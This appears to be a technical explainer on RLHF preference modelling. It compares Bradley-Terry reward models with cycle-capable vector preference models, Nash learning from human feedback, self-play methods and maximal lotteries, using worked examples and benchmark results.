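Users choose a over b 69 percent of the time. But they choose b over c 5.6 percent of the time and a over c only 4.2 percent of the time, because of the few users who love b. Suppose c makes up 95 percent of the responses that the developer draws for comparison, and a and b make up 2.5 percent each. Then nearly all comparisons that involve a or b are against c, so the BTL fit gives b a higher score than a.

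This error would be harmless if the policy could produce c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A moderate limit on how far the policy can depart from the reference model then lets it shift probability between a and b but not produce c often. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b, for an average utility of about 0.05, while always producing a would give 0.19.

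The example requires the developer to collect comparisons on responses very unlike those of the reference model. RLHF's distortion can be even worse, with no upper limit at any fixed κ, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Game-theoretic training, which replaces the single reward with a contest between policies, keeps its distortion at D(κ) in all these settings.

These bounds describe the worst population rather than a typical one, and nobody has established what value of κ fits real users. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do when the policy can depart only so far from the reference model and the compared responses come from that model. They know only that the worst case is at least as bad as without the limit, so the exponential result does not establish how badly RLHF can do for developers who collect comparisons this way.

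## Can alignment work without a single reward score?

A reward model that gives each response one number cannot represent a majority cycle, and even when there is no cycle, it can give the higher score to the response that the majority likes less. Developers can instead model the preference between two responses directly and train the policy to win comparisons rather than earn a high score.

### Reading two responses at once

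The most flexible preference model is a network that reads the prompt and both responses together. In the usual design, the developer joins the three texts and trains a language model to predict which response the rater chose (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*). Such a network can represent any table of choice probabilities.

The output also depends on which response comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces this position bias but does not remove it. If f(a, b) is the network's probability for a when a comes first, the developer can run both orders and use

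P(a, b) = [f(a, b) + 1 − f(b, a)] / 2

which guarantees that P(a, b) and P(b, a) sum to one. But the cost grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing 64 responses in both orders takes 4,032 runs of the network, whereas a reward model needs 64.

### One vector per response

A cheaper approach gives each response a short list of numbers and computes every preference from two such lists. Chen and Joachims proposed a model of this kind in 2016 for games and other contests. As Makhijani and Ugander describe it, each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for vulnerability. In one version, the log-odds of a over b are

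blade(a) · chest(b) − blade(b) · chest(a)

plus an ordinary difference in scores. Swapping a and b changes the sign, a property called skew-symmetry.

Suppose blade and chest are single numbers and the score difference is left out. Each option is then a point (a₁, a₂) on a plane, and the log-odds of a over b are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ = (length of a) · (length of b) · sin(angle from a to b)

where lengths are distances from the origin and angles run anticlockwise. Option a therefore beats b if b is less than half a turn anticlockwise from a.

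Placing A, B and C at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees produces Condorcet's cycle. Each is a third of a turn from the next, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every vector has length 0.895, the log-odds of each win are 0.895² × 0.866, or about 0.69, which makes each probability two thirds.

BTL is the special case in which a response with score r has the vector (r, 1), so the formula gives r(a) − r(b). These points all lie on a horizontal line above the origin, so their directions are within half a turn of one another and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

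The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues adds up the log-odds from several planes. A language model processes each response once and outputs its vector, so 64 responses again need only 64 runs and some quick arithmetic. Another part of the network sets the weight of each plane based on the prompt. With enough planes, the model can represent any table without zeros. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the skew-symmetric form to older theories of utility that allow cycles, one of which Fishburn developed in the early 1980s.

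Two numbers per response, which place it as a vector in a plane, are enough for any three options but not for every larger set. Huang and colleagues prove that a single plane cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats all its members. That response would need every member to lie within half a turn of it in the same direction, but the members of a cycle surround the origin. Adding a second plane solves the problem, because one plane can represent the cycle and the other the best response's advantage. Huang and colleagues also claim that any fixed number of planes fails for some cycles, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. Other vectors can give the same probabilities while leaving room for a response that beats every member.

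Makhijani and Ugander propose a different model, in which each option has three scores. After random noise is added to the scores, the option that is ahead on at least two of them wins the comparison. Three responses that rank differently on accuracy, clarity and brevity can then form a majority cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. The model can reproduce any pairwise win probabilities for three options.

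### Accuracy on cyclic and ordinary data

These models clearly outperform BTL when the data contain strong cycles, but the results are mixed on ordinary comparisons of AI responses. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, using the best vector size tested for each row.

| Data | Tested by | BTL | Model that allows cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cycles | Zhang and colleagues | 50.0 to 62.9 | 100.0 |
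| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.93 | 56.40 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.10 | 70.08 |
| StarCraft II matches | Lee and Chen | 71.3 | 76.6 |
| Professional tennis | Lee and Chen | 65.8 | 65.2 |

The researchers constructed the cycles in the first row from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using a different quality to decide each pair. The cycles did not come from disagreement between raters. Any set of scores agrees with at most two of the three preferences in such a cycle, so BTL could not have exceeded 66.7 percent. The result confirms that the vector model can learn cycles, but it does not show how common they are.

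The gain of more than seven points on RewardBench is harder to interpret because the test contains no cycles. Each item has one preferred and one rejected response, so a good enough set of scores could get every item right. The vectors may have just made training easier for a small network. When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model and tested them on the newer RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses, the vector model led BTL by only half a point with Gemma and tied with it on Llama.

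Sports data show more clearly when allowing cycles helps. Lee and Chen's model, which does not fix the number of planes in advance, improves on BTL by five points for StarCraft II, where the best strategy depends on the opponent's. It does slightly worse than BTL for tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that tennis professionals need an all-round game because opponents quickly exploit any weakness, and that a single score per player therefore works well.

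### Nash learning from human feedback

A model that allows cycles may have no best response for the policy to aim at, so training needs a different goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, take the goal from game theory. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a preference model that reads both responses. The developer can start from a language model prompted to compare two answers and then train it on human choices.
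2. Define the win rate of one policy against another as the chance that a rater prefers a response from the first to a response from the second: W(π, π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y, y′), summed over all pairs of responses.
3. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy. One receives W(π, π′) and the other receives 1 − W(π, π′).
4. Train the policy whose lowest win rate, against any opponent, is as high as possible.

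No policy can guarantee a win probability above one half, because the opponent could choose the same policy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees one half. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls the policy a von Neumann winner, and credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this way of learning from human feedback.

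Developers can't search through every possible opponent, so Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round, the current policy produces one response and an opponent produces another. The opponent blends the current policy with the initial policy by giving each response a probability proportional to a weighted geometric mean of its probabilities under the two. The preference model then estimates the probability that a rater would prefer the current policy's response, and this probability is the reward for a reinforcement-learning update. A variant called Nash-EMA uses an average of past policies as the opponent.

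Maximizing the win rate differs from maximizing the average reward even if BTL is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues point out. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 3, while another gives a response that scores 10 in 40 percent of cases and one that scores 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 4 compared with 3, but raters would choose its response only 43 percent of the time. The two goals agree if a policy can always produce the best response, but they can conflict when a penalty or a limited network prevents that.

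### When the solution mixes

In Condorcet's cycle, the solution without a penalty is to produce each response a third of the time. Against this policy, A wins 1/2 of its comparisons with itself, 2/3 with B and 1/3 with C, an average of 1/2. The same is true of B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time on average. A policy that always produced A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

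In other three-way cycles, each response's share is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. In the running example with P(A, C) at 0.4, the margins above one half are 0.1 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. The policy therefore produces A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each, although B has the most wins overall. A's share is large because C, the only response that beats A, loses heavily to B, the only response that A beats.

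In the reversal example, where a BTL fit ranks B first, the solution is to always produce A. A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.60, so this policy wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes produces B or C.

The same reasoning applies to every table without ties. If there is a Condorcet winner, the solution is to produce it every time. Otherwise, every response loses to some other by a majority, so the policy must randomize among several responses.

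Developers normally keep the penalty for departing from the reference model, and apply it to both players. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the equilibrium is then unique, and identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who choose better options more often but not always. The policy satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y, π)/β) / Z

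where P(y, π) is the chance that y beats a response from the policy itself. With a uniform reference model, the reversal example has these solutions:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.374 | 0.274 |
| 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 0.559 | 0.400 | 0.041 |
| 0.02 | 0.921 | 0.078 | 0.001 |

With a strong penalty, Nash learning still favours B. A overtakes B only when C makes up less than one eighth of the policy's own responses. In Nash learning the policy is its own opponent, so as it stops producing C, B loses the easy wins over C that had put it ahead. IPO has the same threshold, but it draws opponents from a fixed distribution, so C's share never falls.

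### Self-play and maximal lotteries

Training two policies against each other takes a lot of compute. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) shows that a single policy can play against itself instead, because both players have the same choices and opposite interests. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, compares them with one another, and rewards each one according to the share of comparisons it wins.

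A related method, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), uses an update that Huang and colleagues write as

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y, π))

where η sets the size of the step. Responses that beat the current policy more than half the time become more common relative to those that don't.

When preferences form a cycle, the policy does not converge under this update. Suppose that in Condorcet's cycle, with η = 6, a policy starts by producing A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. C beats A, so C's probability rises, and after four updates the probabilities are 0.29, 0.12 and 0.58. B beats C, so B's probability rises next. The swings also grow, because the product of the three probabilities is highest when they are equal, and every update lowers it unless they are already equal. The average of all the policies still approaches the equilibrium, but a developer would have to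 store the old policies to use it.

Some algorithms avoid this problem. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy in Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium with a penalty, at least when every response has its own adjustable probability. Raheja and Pochhi cite a similar result for EGPO, which takes a trial step, then uses the preferences at the new point to choose the actual step. A large language model doesn't exactly meet the assumptions of such proofs, because changing the probability of one response also changes others.

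The equilibrium without a penalty is also known in voting theory as a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. It is a lottery over the options that no other lottery would beat on average in majority comparisons. If the voters are raters and the options are responses, this lottery is the policy that Nash learning is designed to find.

Voting theorists value maximal lotteries partly because adding exact copies of an option does not affect the result. If a developer adds a second copy of A to Condorcet's cycle, the two copies split A's one-third probability. If copies of C are added to the reversal example, the maximal lottery still always picks A, whereas a BTL fit would move further towards B.

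### How likely is a cycle among many responses?

Whether any of this is necessary depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long and colleagues prove that as the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. They also prove that a Condorcet winner is very unlikely to exist, which they welcome because the policy would then keep producing several responses instead of just one.

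In the basic form of the model, there are at least three raters, and each has a complete ranking drawn at random, with every ranking equally likely. Majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, a probability of 1/18. A hundred responses contain 33 separate groups of three, which are independent under this model, so the chance that none of them has a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15 percent. Counting the other possible groups of three can only lower the chance of finding no cycle.

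This result depends heavily on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, the choice probability in the underlying population is one half for every pair of responses, so majorities arise only from which raters happened to take part. Adding raters shrinks the margins towards zero but does not eliminate cycles. Even with a very large number of raters, there is no Condorcet winner among three responses about 9 percent of the time and among ten about 49 percent of the time.

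A little agreement among raters changes this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters share the same ranking of 100 responses and the other 900 rank at random. In each pair, the response higher in the shared ranking then gets about 55 percent of the votes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It fails to win a majority in about one pair in 2,000. A few cycles may still exist among the 100 responses, but the top response has at least a 95 percent chance of beating every other response. The policy would then collapse onto that response even though 90 percent of raters have no tendency to prefer it.

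Real raters agree much more than this about gibberish and obvious errors. They may agree less about the best few responses to a prompt, and a well-trained policy produces mostly those. Cycles among these best responses could therefore be more common than the overall level of agreement suggests.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Huang and colleagues (2026) combined BTL scores with the vectors of the general preference model, so that the scores can represent the ranking and the vectors can represent cycles. They compared the combined model with the general preference model on constructed data in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Both models first learned which response was best, which brought their accuracy to about 75 percent, and then learned the cycle. The combined model learned the best response faster and was more accurate at the end.

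On RewardBench 2, its average accuracy was 57.63 percent with Gemma and 70.95 percent with Llama, 1.7 and 0.85 points above BTL. Changes to the design shifted accuracy by similar amounts. For example, removing the limit on vector lengths from a larger version of the Llama model raised its accuracy from 70.67 to 71.25 percent.

The formula separates the ranking from cycles only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, comparing each response's vector with the average gives that response a score, so the vectors also affect the ranking. In one trained model, where every vector has length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51).

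For training the policy, Huang and colleagues change the balance between the two parts over time. In round t, they use

(1 + λ/√t) · (score difference) + (1 − λ/√t) · (cyclic part)

as the log-odds. With λ = 1, the first round doubles the score difference and ignores the cyclic part, and later rounds gradually bring the cyclic part in. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule raised the win rate, corrected for response length, from 43.00 to 44.75 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the full method reached 46.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for SPPO with BTL and 42.1 percent for SPPO with the general preference model. These figures come from preference models based on Gemma. With Llama the schedule did not always help, and on one benchmark a fixed balance did better in the second round.

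### A Markov chain over responses

Koriyama and Liang avoid both a single score and a game. Their 2026 method imagines a chain of responses in which each step moves from the current response x to a new response y with probability

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y)) / Z(x)

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. If the chain runs for long enough, the share of time it spends on each response settles down, and these shares are the trained policy.

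If U is a difference in scores, every step draws from the same distribution, and the method gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF. Otherwise, the chain converges at a rate that depends on how far U is from the nearest sum of a term for x and a term for y. Koriyama and Liang prove that when this distance is small, the Markov chain and Nash learning behave almost identically. The first step of each approximates RLHF with average preferences as the reward. The second step adds a correction for the part that scores can't represent, and further steps change little, so Koriyama and Liang suggest that two rounds of training may capture most of the benefit. These are mathematical results rather than experiments on language models.

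The two methods can differ greatly when preferences are strongly cyclic. Suppose A beats B, C and D with probability 0.55 each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning without a penalty always produces it. Let U be the log-odds and the reference model be uniform. The chain then spends only 13 percent of its time on A, or less than 0.01 percent if the log-odds count five times as much. From B, for example, it nearly always moves to D, which beats B by much more than A does, so it keeps cycling among B, C and D.

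### Is the extra complexity worth it?

Vector models remove most of the extra computation needed to compare responses, but self-play still requires generating several responses per prompt in every round. Ordinary RLHF also requires generating new responses, but DPO does not.

The benefits for trained policies are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with BTL and with their general preference model, using two training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds each. Policies trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates in all 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, but lower win rates in 10 of them after correction for response length. In one comparison, their responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the policy trained with BTL. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a judge's preference for longer answers. The judges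 were language models, as in Munos and colleagues' test on summaries.

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent, and a chatbot's users aren't opponents. But the guarantee makes sense even without an opponent, because it means that raters wouldn't prefer any other policy to this one more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues' distortion bounds also support Nash learning when the goal is to avoid a very low average utility.

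The solution still depends on which responses are available. If B is removed from Condorcet's cycle, C beats A, so the policy switches from choosing each response a third of the time to always choosing C, although nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. Munos and colleagues argue that reward models depend on the alternatives in a different way, because each score reflects the responses in the training data. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so in principle its output for A and B doesn't depend on how often raters saw C. In practice, it still needs enough data to predict preferences well for the pairs that matter.

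Munos and colleagues also argue that mixing reflects the diversity of human preferences. In their example, three types of people each have one firm preference and are indifferent between the other pairs, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, the equilibrium produces the three responses with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Maximizing a BTL reward without a penalty would always produce the first response, and a small change in the shares could switch it entirely to the second. A penalty would make this switch gradual, though, because the BTL scores are almost equal.

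But mixing protects minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 percent of people prefer a to b, Nash learning without a penalty always produces a. For the population in the reversal example, it always produces A, although B is arguably the better compromise.

Even in a true cycle, it is unclear whether people want a random answer. In Condorcet's population, the mixed policy gives everyone their favourite a third of the time and their last choice a third of the time. Always producing A would give the same results on average, but the same people would get their last choice every time. The mixed policy is therefore fairer to people who use the system repeatedly. It is harder to defend when the cycle comes from position bias or from raters who switch between criteria, because the randomness then reflects errors in the data. If one of the responses is unsafe, a third of users would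 receive it.

When the cycle comes from groups with different tastes, a developer could do better by finding out which group each user belongs to and always giving them their favourite. The developer cannot identify these groups from pooled comparisons, so they would have to ask users or link several answers from the same person.
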